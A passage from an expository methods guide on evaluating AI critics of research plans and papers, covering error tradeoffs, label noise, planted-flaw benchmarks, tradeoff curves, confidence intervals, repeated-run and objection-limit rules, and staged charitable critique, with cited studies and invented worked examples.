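When plans were worded confidently, high certainty from the critic hardly made a pass more reliable. Of the 135 plans it passed, 37% were flawed, and of the 90 it passed with a certainty of 4 or 5, 30 (33%) were flawed. With modest wording, 29% of all passed plans were flawed, compared with 20% of those passed with high certainty. These percentages depend on the base rate of flawed plans, whereas the share of flawed plans that pass with high certainty (30% for confident wording) doesn't, so a report should give both.

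### Letting the critic abstain

A critic that may answer "undecided" should make fewer errors on the ideas it does decide. If it leaves all the low-certainty passes in the table undecided and lets the rejections stand, it decides 155 of the 200 confidently worded plans. Its error rate on those 155 is 29%, compared with 32.5% on all 200. Repeating this for every certainty cutoff gives a curve of error rate against the share of cases decided. The curve is flat if certainty carries no information about correctness.

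The user still has to decide what to do with the undecided plans. If the user drops them, A falls from 50% to 30%, but D rises from 15% to 40%. Having a person review them instead would take that person's time.

A decision can also require two different critics to agree. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to the experiments they supposedly came from. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 102 claims in the main test, and 11% of these approvals were wrong. When a strict checking program also had to approve, only one of 52 approvals was wrong, but the share of traceable claims approved fell from 97% to 54%.

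A critic can be made to abstain when it lacks evidence instead of when it is uncertain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a program changes a "supported" or "refuted" verdict to "not enough information" unless the judge has found at least one passage that backs the verdict. To judge a research plan, the critic would have to quote the part that rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The only part of the student's plan it could quote is "We have verified", which shouldn't count, so the critic would have to leave the plan undecided.

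## Measuring the whole tradeoff curve

To draw a critic's tradeoff curve, we need a set of ideas already labelled sound or flawed, and a score from the critic for each one. The scores are easy to collect, but the labels are much harder to get right, and mistakes in them change both D and A.

### What wrong labels do

Suppose a critic truly has a D of 0.02 and an A of 0.02, and one label in ten is wrong. Of 100 ideas labelled sound, 90 really are sound, and the critic dismisses about 2 of them. The other 10 are flawed, and it correctly rejects nearly all of those too. Its measured D is therefore about 0.12, six times the true value. If e is the share of "sound" labels that are wrong,

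measured D = (1 − e)D + e(1 − A).

Measured A follows the same formula, with D and A swapped and e taken from the ideas labelled flawed. Label errors change the measured rates of a poor critic much less. If its true D and A were both 0.40, the same labels would raise each to only 0.42. So the better the critic, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from wrong labels.

The formula assumes the labeller's mistakes are independent of the critic's. If confident wording fools both, they will both accept some of the same flawed ideas, and the measured A can be too low.

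Physics benchmarks show how far label errors can distort a strong model's results. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, and the best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have missed several more. The experts who had contributed those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and in every such case the agent's answer was correct.

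In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined 308 cases from six benchmarks in which a model's answer had been marked wrong. Only 19 were the model's mistakes. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a formula that was algebraically identical to the reference. These figures don't mean that most labels in the benchmarks were bad, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions on which the model had failed every attempt, and bad labels are more common among those.

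A random sample of the cases where the critic agrees with the label needs rechecking, as well as the disagreements. The critic's verdict is just a yes or a no, so it will often match a wrong label by chance. Rechecking only the disagreements corrects the label errors that lower the critic's score but leaves those that raise it. Rechecking only the apparent failures is fairly safe in physics, because a wrong answer will hardly ever match a wrong reference number by chance.

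### Experts, experiments and citations

Expert judgements of the plan come closest to the definition of soundness used here, but experts disagree a lot. The rates that Ho and colleagues publish for their 327 expert-labelled proposals imply that the conference reviewers had called 119 sound, while the experts called 86 sound. The two groups agreed on 260 proposals. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 that the reviewers had called sound.

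That disagreement affects D much more than A. For the same verdicts under the neutral prompt, the models' mean D was 16.5% against the reviewers' labels and 8.9% against the experts'. Mean A was about 65% with either set of labels. The reviewers had seen finished papers, which explains some of the difference. Only one expert read each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much of the rest is ordinary disagreement between experts. Having two experts label at least some of the ideas would give an estimate.

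Experts may also share the critic's biases. If they mark sound but unusual ideas as flawed, dismissing those ideas counts as a correct rejection and passing them counts as a false acceptance. The measured D is then too low for the ideas that a charitable prompt is meant to save.

An experiment's result is an unreliable label for its soundness, because a sound experiment can refute its hypothesis and a flawed one can produce an impressive result. If "it worked" counts as sound, a critic that passes a careful test of a false claim is counted as making a false acceptance, which raises A. A critic that objects to test data leaking into training is counted as making a false dismissal if the leak produced a high score, which raises D. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which the gap between how promising ideas looked and how they turned out could widen after implementation.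 For that reason, Ho and colleagues don't claim that their labels predict results. A better label from execution would record whether the experiment, once run, could have answered the question. For the student with the arithmetic problems, this means checking whether there was a control, whatever happened to the model's accuracy.

There is also a selection problem, because people mostly run the ideas that the critic passed. That gives the share of passed ideas that are sound, but neither D nor A, both of which require knowing what was among the rejected ideas. Running a random sample of the rejections fixes this. Suppose a critic passes 100 ideas, of which 70 turn out to be sound, and rejects 200. A lab runs 20 of the rejected ideas and finds that 6 are sound, so about 60 of the 200 probably are. D is then roughly 60/130, or 46%, and A is 30/170, or 18%. (With only 20 rejected ideas in the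 sample, these estimates are very rough.)

Later citations are the weakest of these labels because they measure attention. Popular flawed ideas are labelled good, so rejecting one counts as a false dismissal, and accepting a sound idea that nobody followed up counts as a false acceptance. This inflates both error rates for a critic that judges soundness and makes a critic that only recognises fashionable topics look better than it is.

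### Planted flaws and clean controls

Someone who adds a flaw to a sound plan knows exactly what is wrong with the result. It is just as important to test the critic on the original plan as a control, because otherwise a critic that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses such pairs to test models that recommend products, books and films. Each faulty request differs from a clean one in a single premise. For instance, a user might ask for a book printed in type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. The models weren't told to look for faults. On average, the 11 models caught 51.5% of the 4,623 faulty requests, which makes A 48.5%. Judging how well they tell faulty requests from clean ones also requires their answers to the clean versions. If they criticise about half of those too, they are only guessing. If they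 criticise hardly any, there is probably room to make them stricter.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had AI models insert 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general content, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve review systems then read one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper.

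Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A long prompt with detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. Detection generally rose with severity, though the strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Testing only with blatant flaws would therefore make A look too low, while including very small ones would make it look too high. A subtle general error in this benchmark could be a typo, and a critic that misses a typo hasn't accepted an unsound study. The benchmark also leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments, which are the flaws that matter most in a research plan.

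Nobody had tampered with the clean copies, but they could still have flaws of their own. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 untouched machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper. The adjudicators, mostly other models, judged only 12 of them clearly false, and many of the others presumably pointed to real problems. Counting every objection to an untouched paper as a false alarm would have greatly overstated the reviewer's errors. Similarly, if a "clean" research plan has a natural flaw that nobody noticed, rejecting it raises the measured D. An expert should therefore check the clean plans before they serve as controls.

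Deleting the control from the student's plan can also leave surrounding sentences that no longer fit together, and the critic may react to the clumsy text without noticing the missing control. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, deals with this by pairing each subtle planted defect with a sham edit, which rewrites the text in a similar style without adding a defect. For the student's plan, the sham edit would reword the sentence about the control but keep the control. If the critic rejects the sham version about as often as the broken one, its verdicts give little evidence of whether it can spot a missing control.

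### From scores to a curve

Once the labels are in place, the procedure is simple:

1. Give the critic each idea in a separate conversation and ask for a score.
2. Start with a threshold so high that no idea passes, then lower it one score at a time until every idea passes.
3. At each threshold, calculate D from the sound ideas and A from the flawed ones.
4. Plot 1 − D against A and join the points with straight lines.
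5. Repeat this with each prompt on the same ideas, and draw the curves on the same axes.

A user could reach any point on the straight lines by choosing at random between the neighboring thresholds. For example, passing every idea that scores 8 or more and flipping a coin for each idea that scores 7 gives the point halfway between those for thresholds 7 and 8.

We should compare the prompts at equal values of A, because the same score can mean different things under different prompts. A charitable prompt might give an 8 to an idea that gets a 6 under a strict one, even if both prompts rank all the ideas in the same order. Their curves would be identical in that case, because the rankings are the same.

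The kind of score determines how much of the curve we can see. A rating from 1 to 10 allows at most nine thresholds between "pass everything" and "pass nothing", and often fewer, since models tend to give most ideas the same few ratings. If 60% of the ideas get a 7, no threshold can separate them, and a large part of the curve is a single straight line.

Asking for a probability from 0 to 100 doesn't guarantee a finer scale, because a model that only ever answers 70, 80, 85 or 90 is using only four points. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the curve depends only on how they order the ideas. A critic that says 90% when it should say 60% can still have an excellent curve. The prompt has to ask for the probability that the method can test the claim, not for the critic's confidence in its verdict, which is equally high for a firm pass and a firm rejection.

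Verdicts and confidence ratings can be combined, however. The prompts that Ho and colleagues used collect a low or high label and a confidence from 1 to 5. Putting the most confident rejections at the bottom and the most confident passes at the top gives a scale with ten steps, so their existing data could yield a rough curve for every model without a single new query. (On their scale a 1 means that the model couldn't assess the proposal, so the two middle steps mean almost the same thing.)

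Token probabilities are finer still. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and some providers let users see these numbers. The probability of "sound" relative to "flawed" at the verdict is almost continuous, so ties are rare. But if the model has just written a page explaining why the plan is flawed, the probability of "flawed" will be near 1 even if the decision was close. Asking for the verdict before the explanation avoids this, though the model can then do less reasoning before it answers.

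Finally, the score can be the share of repeated runs in which the critic passes the idea. Ten runs give only eleven possible scores, and they are noisy. An idea with an even chance of passing each run can easily get anything from 2 to 8 passes. Repeated runs also can't separate a sound plan from a flawed one if the critic passes both every time or rejects both every time.

### Two opposite reviewers with the same judgement

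Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the AI reviewer from *The AI Scientist*, an early system for automating research, on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. The labels were the conference's decisions, so A is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer accepted, and D is the share of accepted papers that it rejected. The models are old, but the table still shows clearly what a threshold can hide.

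| Reviewer | A, own verdict | D, own verdict | A, score threshold | D, score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (threshold 8) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini (threshold 6) | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, no example review (threshold 6) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, one example review (threshold 6) | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Sonnet's own verdicts were far too generous and GPT-4o-mini's far too harsh. When the researchers ignored those verdicts and accepted papers based on a minimum score instead, the two reviewers landed at nearly the same point on the tradeoff curve. Their thresholds for acceptance differed, but they were about equally able to tell the papers apart, and neither did it very well. A reviewer that accepted 20% of papers at random would have a D of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Sonnet.

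Balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − D and 1 − A, rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for Sonnet, but its judgement may not have improved. This average has to be close to 0.50 near either end of any tradeoff curve, so a good critic with an extreme threshold scores about the same as random guessing.

The published table also has a column for the area under the curve, but in every AI reviewer's row it equals balanced accuracy. The two are equal when the area is calculated by joining a single operating point to the two corners of the plot with straight lines, so the column gives no information about the rest of the curve. Adding Sonnet's own verdicts as a second point would raise its area from 0.59 to about 0.61. Because the number of thresholds can change the area, it helps to check how many were used before comparing published areas.

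A newer version of the reviewer combines five reviews and has a model, acting as area chair, make the final decision. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested it on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. It had an A of 0.52 and a D of 0.17. Human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment used for comparison had the reverse, an A of 0.17 and a D of 0.52, so the AI reviewer matches them on balanced accuracy. But a lab that replaced its human reviewers with this one would accept three times as many of the bad papers.

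On papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training, A was 0.45 and D was again 0.17. The researchers see the difference in A as a possible sign of contamination, but it could be chance because each estimate of A has a margin of error of about 0.10.

### A sweep with one useful point

Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval at a range of thresholds. The system looks up the literature on each method in a proposal, scores each method from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. On the 350 proposals where it could score every method, it had the following error rates, shown next to those of direct prompting on the same proposals.

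| Critic | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval, threshold 5 or 6 | 100% | 0% |
| ScholarEval, threshold 7 | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| ScholarEval, threshold 8 | 66.0% | 26.7% |
| Neutral prompt | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| Strict prompt | 9.7% | 73.7% |

Three of the four thresholds are practically useless, and the results change sharply between 7 and 8. The score is an average, so it can fall between whole numbers, and thresholds such as 7.5 and 8.5 would add points to the curve without any extra runs. The current sweep doesn't help someone who can tolerate accepting at most 20% of flawed ideas.

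The curve suggests that at threshold 8, ScholarEval's literature search achieves no better a tradeoff than choosing randomly between the two prompts. Suppose we roll a die for each proposal and use the neutral prompt on a roll of 1 to 4 and the strict prompt on a 5 or 6. This gives an A of about 65% and a D of about 26%, at least as good as ScholarEval's 66% and 27%. The researchers consider ScholarEval at this threshold a modestly better classifier than either prompt because its macro F1 is higher, but that summary score tends to reward balanced errors.

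### Area under the curve and the part that matters

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sound idea scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented strict critic from the first section has an AUC of 0.75.

Here is that critic again, next to an invented charitable version of it.

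| A | D, plain prompt | D, charitable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The charitable prompt's AUC is also 0.75 to two decimals, but the two prompts' curves cross at an A of 0.38, so the better choice depends on how many flawed ideas a user can tolerate. If the limit is 20% of flawed ideas getting through, the plain prompt is better because it dismisses 15 fewer of every 100 sound ideas. The charitable prompt is better for a user willing to let half of the flawed ideas through.

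Partial area addresses this by counting only the range of A that the user would accept. For A from 0 to 0.20, the area is 0.070 under the plain curve and 0.049 under the charitable one. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average share of sound ideas passed, which is 35% for the plain prompt and 24% for the charitable one. The user should choose the range before seeing the curves because, when curves cross, either prompt can have the larger area depending on the range. If the user already knows the exact A they would accept, comparing D at that A is simpler.

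### When few of the ideas are sound

A lab can measure D and A on a balanced test set, then use Bayes' rule, as in the first section, to estimate how likely a passed idea is to be good in its own pile of ideas. For the human and AI reviewers with the reversed error rates, the base rate can come from the AI reviewer's test, where the conference accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers. At that base rate, 56% of the papers the AI reviewer passed would be good, compared with 69% for the human reviewers.

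Now suppose only 100 papers in 1,000 are good. The AI reviewer passes 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so 15% of the papers it passes are good. The human reviewers pass 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of the papers they pass are good. The AI reviewer finds many more of the good papers, but most of the papers it passes are bad, and someone has to sort through them.

When few ideas are sound, the share of a critic's passes that are correct depends heavily on A, the rate at which it accepts flawed ideas, and a small A is hard to measure. If a very strict critic passes half of the sound ideas and 1 of 50 flawed ones in a test, its measured A is 2%. In a pile where a tenth of the ideas are sound, that rate would make 74% of its passes correct. But one acceptance out of 50 is compatible with a true A from about 0.4% to 10.5%, and across that range the share of correct passes falls from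 94% to 35%. A lab that expects few sound ideas should therefore put most of its labelling effort into flawed ones.

### How wide the intervals are

Suppose a critic dismisses 10 of 50 sound ideas, so D is 0.20. The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/50), or 0.057. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 0.11 to 0.33. So 50 labelled sound ideas are too few to tell whether this critic dismisses one sound idea in nine or one in three. With 200 sound ideas and the same D, the interval would be 0.15 to 0.26.

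Comparing two prompts on the same ideas is more efficient because the difficulty of the ideas cancels out. Say the plain prompt dismisses 15 of 50 sound ideas and the charitable prompt dismisses 10. If each prompt were tested on a different set of 50, the interval for the difference would run from −7 to 27 percentage points. If both were tested on the same 50, and the charitable prompt accepted 7 ideas that the plain prompt dismissed and dismissed 2 that it accepted, the interval would run from −1 to 21. This is much narrower, but it still doesn't rule out that the prompt made no difference.

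The paired bootstrap is the easiest way to get a confidence interval when comparing whole curves. You draw 50 ideas at random from the 50 sound ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some ideas repeat and others are left out. You then do the same with the flawed ideas. For every idea drawn, you keep the scores from both prompts, then recalculate both curves and the difference between them, such as the difference in D at an A of 0.20. After a couple of thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

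Zubeldia and colleagues compared their review systems this way. On the astrophysics papers, their own system found 70.6% (±6.2 points) of the planted errors, and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 61.3% (±6.6 points). The paired comparison was significant even though these intervals overlap. They drew whole papers instead of single errors because errors in the same paper aren't independent. Likewise, if a set contains several versions of one idea, they all have to be drawn together.

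The bootstrap gives a misleading interval when the sample contains no errors. If a critic dismisses none of the 50 sound ideas, every redraw also has none, and the interval is zero to zero, even though the true D could be as high as 7%. The bootstrap also leaves out variation between runs of the model, unless the critic judges each idea several times and the procedure draws one of those runs at random as well. If someone picks the threshold that looks best on a set of ideas, the error rates on that set will be too low, so the threshold should come from one half of the ideas and the published D and A from the other half.

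### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

So far, a rejection of a flawed idea has counted as correct whatever the critic's reason. Suppose the student drops the control and the critic rejects the plan because 500 problems are too few. The verdict is right, but the student will respond by running the experiment on 1,000 problems, and it still can't test the claim without the control.

Pairs of clean and flawed plans reveal some of these cases. Here are invented verdicts on 100 pairs, where the two plans in each pair differ only in whether the control is present.

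| | Flawed version rejected | Flawed version passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean version passed** | 45 | 25 |
| **Clean version rejected** | 25 | 5 |

D and A are both 30%. The critic rejected 70 of the flawed plans, but in 25 of those pairs it also rejected the clean version, so the missing control can't have decided those rejections. Only the other 45 clearly depended on the flaw. Reading the critic's reasons for those 45 would show whether it cited the missing control.

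In RPCBench, when a model objected to a request, the judges recorded whether it had identified the right fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.55. So besides missing more faults, the weaker model more often misidentified the fault when it did object.

Error rates for objections can differ greatly from error rates for ideas. Zubeldia and colleagues report a false-positive rate, which is the share of objections to clean papers that are false. For their own system on the astrophysics papers, it was 2.8%, or 3 objections out of 106. Those 3 false objections could have been in one paper or spread across up to three, so between 7% and 20% of the 15 papers received at least one. If one false objection is enough to get an idea dismissed, 2.8% badly underestimates D.

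The share of objections that are false can rise while the critic is improving. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9 and raised the share of planted errors it found from 63.9% to 81.1%. But it also cut total objections from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. This share also depends on the type of objection. Across the stronger systems, the adjudicators judged 67% of the mathematical objections to these papers false, compared with 3% of the general ones.

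False objections are harder to identify when nobody planted the flaws. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) scores critics against 1,905 limitations that went unacknowledged in 414 papers, about half of them taken from peer reviews and half from later papers that cited the work. Its best system had a precision of 40.3%, which is the share of its objections that matched a listed limitation. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because a correct objection counts as a mistake if it isn't on the list. The lists average fewer than five limitations per paper, and a separate panel gave the same system's objections a mean validity rating of 4.3, against 2.7 for the weakest system. Some of the limitations taken from later papers also became visible only in hindsight, so a critic reading the original paper could hardly have found them.

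Which count to use depends on how the critique will be used. For an automated system that only decides which ideas get computing time, D and A per idea are enough. A researcher who revises the plan after each critique also needs to know how often the critic identifies the real flaw and how often it leads them to change something that wasn't wrong.

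## Setting strictness without changing the tone of the prompt

Because strict wording affects models so unevenly, it can be better to keep the tone and adjust strictness another way, such as by changing how many times the critic runs or how many objections it may raise.

### Rejecting an idea if any run objects

Under the any-objection rule, the critic judges each idea several times in separate conversations, and one run that finds a serious error is enough to reject the idea. A flawed idea has to pass every run to get through, so A falls as the number of runs grows. A sound idea has to pass every run too, so D rises. If the runs were independent, k runs would give

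A after k runs = Aᵏ

D after k runs = 1 − (1 − D)ᵏ.

The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.6's error rates under Ho and colleagues' neutral prompt. The last column replaces the assumption of independence with a case in which the critic always misses the flaw in half of the flawed ideas and detects it in the rest often enough to keep A the same for a single run.

| Runs | D, independent runs | A, independent runs | A, half the flaws never noticed |
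|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 37.0% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 19.1% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 3.6% | 50.0% |

Five independent runs would give an A of 0.19 and a D of 0.13. Opus's strict prompt did worse on both, with an A of 0.28 and a D of 0.34, so repeated runs look like a much better way to be strict.

Repeated runs of one model on the same text are not independent, however, because they share the same knowledge and habits. A model that doesn't recognise a weak baseline will probably miss it five times in a row. Some flaws are much easier to miss than others, but the formula gives every flawed idea the same chance of passing, so the combined A after k runs stays above Aᵏ. D also rises less than the formula predicts, because the critic tends to reject the same few sound ideas each time. Only a test on labelled ideas can show which of the two errors changes more.

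Majority voting would make a lenient critic more lenient. With the same starting rates and five independent runs, A would rise to 86%, because most runs miss the flaw and outvote the ones that catch it. D would fall almost to zero.

### Results on mathematical proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the any-objection rule on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. A single run of GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of the correct proofs and accepted about 32% of the wrong ones. They scored each method by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of 1 − D and 1 − A. Under the any-objection rule, the score kept rising as they added runs, from 0.78 with one run to 0.87 with twelve, while under majority voting it hardly moved.

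A balanced F1 of 0.87 is possible only if D is at most 23%. If the twelve runs had been independent, D would have reached 62%. GPT-5-mini must therefore have objected to many of the same correct proofs across runs. These shared errors made the rule work better here than the formula predicts.

The researchers got nearly the same score as twelve full readings, with about a fifth of the tokens, by giving each run something different to check. The model first reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops at the first error. This gave an A of 16%, a D of 14% and a balanced F1 of 0.85.

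Some of that D comes from wrong labels. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. They found critical errors in 10 and minor slips in another 6. The objection was nonsense in only 4. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so running a critic like that more times mostly creates more chances for a false objection.

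*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule with a rewriting step. A model splits the proof into short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. The paper reports precision and recall curves for one to eight runs. On competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with or without the rewriting, but with it the model wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

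Their hardest test had 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One direct reading by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and further readings found almost nothing new. If the misses had been independent, a second reading would have brought the total to 79%. With the rewriting, one run found 66%, and more runs raised this only to 71%, a gain of about one error. (The researchers reused a single rewrite for all the runs here, which may have made the runs more alike.)

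### From proofs to research ideas

There seems to be no published test of the any-objection rule on labelled research ideas, and results from proofs may not carry over to them. A proof fails if one necessary step is wrong, so one correct objection is enough to reject it. A research plan nearly always has weaknesses, and most of them don't stop it from testing its claim. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 untouched machine-learning papers, it raised almost nine objections per paper. If each run has some chance of mistaking a minor weakness for a serious one, D could rise much faster for ideas than it did for proofs.

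The prompt therefore needs a definition of a serious error. Huang and colleagues told their verifier to treat a proof as correct if its only problems were minor and easy to fix. An equivalent for research plans might be:

> Call an objection serious only if you can describe how the experiment could give the same result whether or not the claim is true.
> List all other weaknesses as minor, and do not reject the idea because of them.

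Checking a plan paragraph by paragraph may also work less well than checking a proof in pieces. A run that concentrates on one paragraph could find nothing wrong with it even though the plan lacks a control. It would probably be better to give each run a different question, such as what else could explain the expected result, or whether test data could leak into training. Even then, extra runs can't help with a flaw that the critic notices but underrates every time.

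One batch of runs is enough to measure the rule on ideas. Suppose the critic judges each labelled idea ten times and rejects one of them twice. The probability that five runs drawn at random from those ten all pass that idea is 56/252, or 22%. Averaging this probability over the flawed ideas gives A for five runs, and averaging it over the sound ideas gives 1 − D. The same ten runs also give the rates for every smaller number of runs. The result can then be compared with a strict prompt at equal A. For Opus, the test is whether repeated neutral runs reach an A of 28% with a D below 34%.

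### Limiting the number of objections

If one serious objection is enough to reject an idea, a critic that may raise more objections is stricter. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a control of this kind into CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code. A search procedure makes the model quote one more passage and criticise it, keeps the most promising versions, and repeats this until there are 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

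predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more of the real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. In the experiment, critiques averaged two to five criticised passages depending on the setting, and switching settings required no retraining. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would best help people rate code for training other models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance than the model did at any setting.

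The evidence on recent models' objections is much better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
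|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. The limit of five may explain part of this, since a reviewer with no limit has room for minor points.

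The scientists' comments show where the models were too strict. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that a model had criticised something the field accepts as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its fits, but the expert explained that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments were about overly harsh demands. More runs would probably make both problems worse under the any-objection rule, because a model that misjudges a field's standards will do so in every run.

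Switching models between runs may help less than hoped. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms by different AI models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, versus about 3% of pairs by different humans. List length explains some of this difference, because two long lists produce many more unrelated pairs. After roughly adjusting for length, a model's criticism had about 0.9 counterparts in another model's list, while a human's had about 0.3 in another human's. The models may often have agreed because the problem was real, but a second model still added less that was new than a second human did.

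Kim and colleagues also built PeerReview Bench, which automatically scores AI reviewers on precision and recall across 78 papers. Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that a judging model considers correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the best human objections that the AI reviewer also raised. A human objection counts among the best if two experts rated it highly on all three counts.

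| Reviewer | Objections per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 objections | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7, no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 raised twice as many objections and found many more of the important problems, with no loss of precision. But weak objections rose from about 0.2 to 0.3 per paper, and that count matters more than precision if a single objection can get an idea rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 raised four times as many objections in OpenAIReview as it did under the limit of five, but recall rose by only two points and weak objections rose from about one to eight per paper. OpenAIReview also uses different prompts and tools from the system with that limit, so the limit may not be the only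 cause.

These figures don't give D or A, because they describe objections and the benchmark contains only papers that were eventually published. One could measure D and A by running the critic on labelled ideas at several limits and rejecting every idea that receives a serious objection. The prompt should ask for "up to" a given number of objections, because asking for an exact number can lead the critic to invent some.

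### A charitable reading followed by a strict test

Splitting the critique into stages can combine a charitable reading with the usual standard for passing an idea:

1. The critic restates the idea in its strongest form. It labels each part of the design as stated, implied or added, and quotes the words behind everything stated or implied.
2. In a new conversation, a model compares the restatement with the original and corrects any label that the quotation doesn't support.
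3. In another new conversation, a model judges the restated idea strictly, without the parts labelled as added.
4. A final check compares each serious objection with the original text and drops any that the restatement caused.

The labels are a record of repairs. For the student with the arithmetic problems, the record might look like this:

| Part of the design | Label | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
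| An irrelevant number in each of 500 problems | Stated | "500 word problems" |
| Control sentences without a number | Implied | "matched insertions" |
| Control sentences of the same length | Added | None |

If the student had never written "matched insertions", the control would be an addition too. The third stage would then correctly reject the plan for having no control. The author can still receive the added parts as suggestions. An automated system could run the repaired plan instead, provided it judges that plan separately and records the original as rejected.

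A restatement with quotations should prevent an AI reviewer from calling something missing when it is in the paper. Kim and colleagues' experts noted this mistake in 37 of the 260 comments on weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised an air-quality study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the study gave an equation for correcting it.

The best evidence for the whole design comes from the work on proofs. Barkallah and colleagues also rewrite the argument, check the rewrite against the original, test the rewrite strictly, and then compare the objections with the original. They tell the rewriting model not to "silently fix the proof" and the final model not to excuse a gap because the rewrite repaired it. The strict test separates real gaps from omitted routine steps and from errors with an easy local fix.

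When the researchers removed the last stage, so that the final model had to accept every objection to the rewrite, the system did worse than a direct reading of the original proof. Removing only the check on the rewrite's faithfulness lowered accuracy slightly and reduced computation by about a quarter. That check may matter more for research ideas, because a short, vague plan leaves the model more to fill in than a written proof does.

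This is evidence for rewriting and checking, but not for charity. Barkallah and colleagues wanted a rewrite that was no stronger than the original. They tested only proofs, though they expect the approach to carry over to empirical science. No one has tested whether a model can infer what a vague author meant without improving the plan.

A test would need sound plans with a vaguely described control and flawed plans with no control. If the staged design works, it should dismiss fewer of the vague sound plans than a single prompt does at the same A. The single prompt should get the same amount of computing, for instance four runs under the any-objection rule to match four stages. Running the staged design without the record of repairs would also help show whether the record makes a difference.

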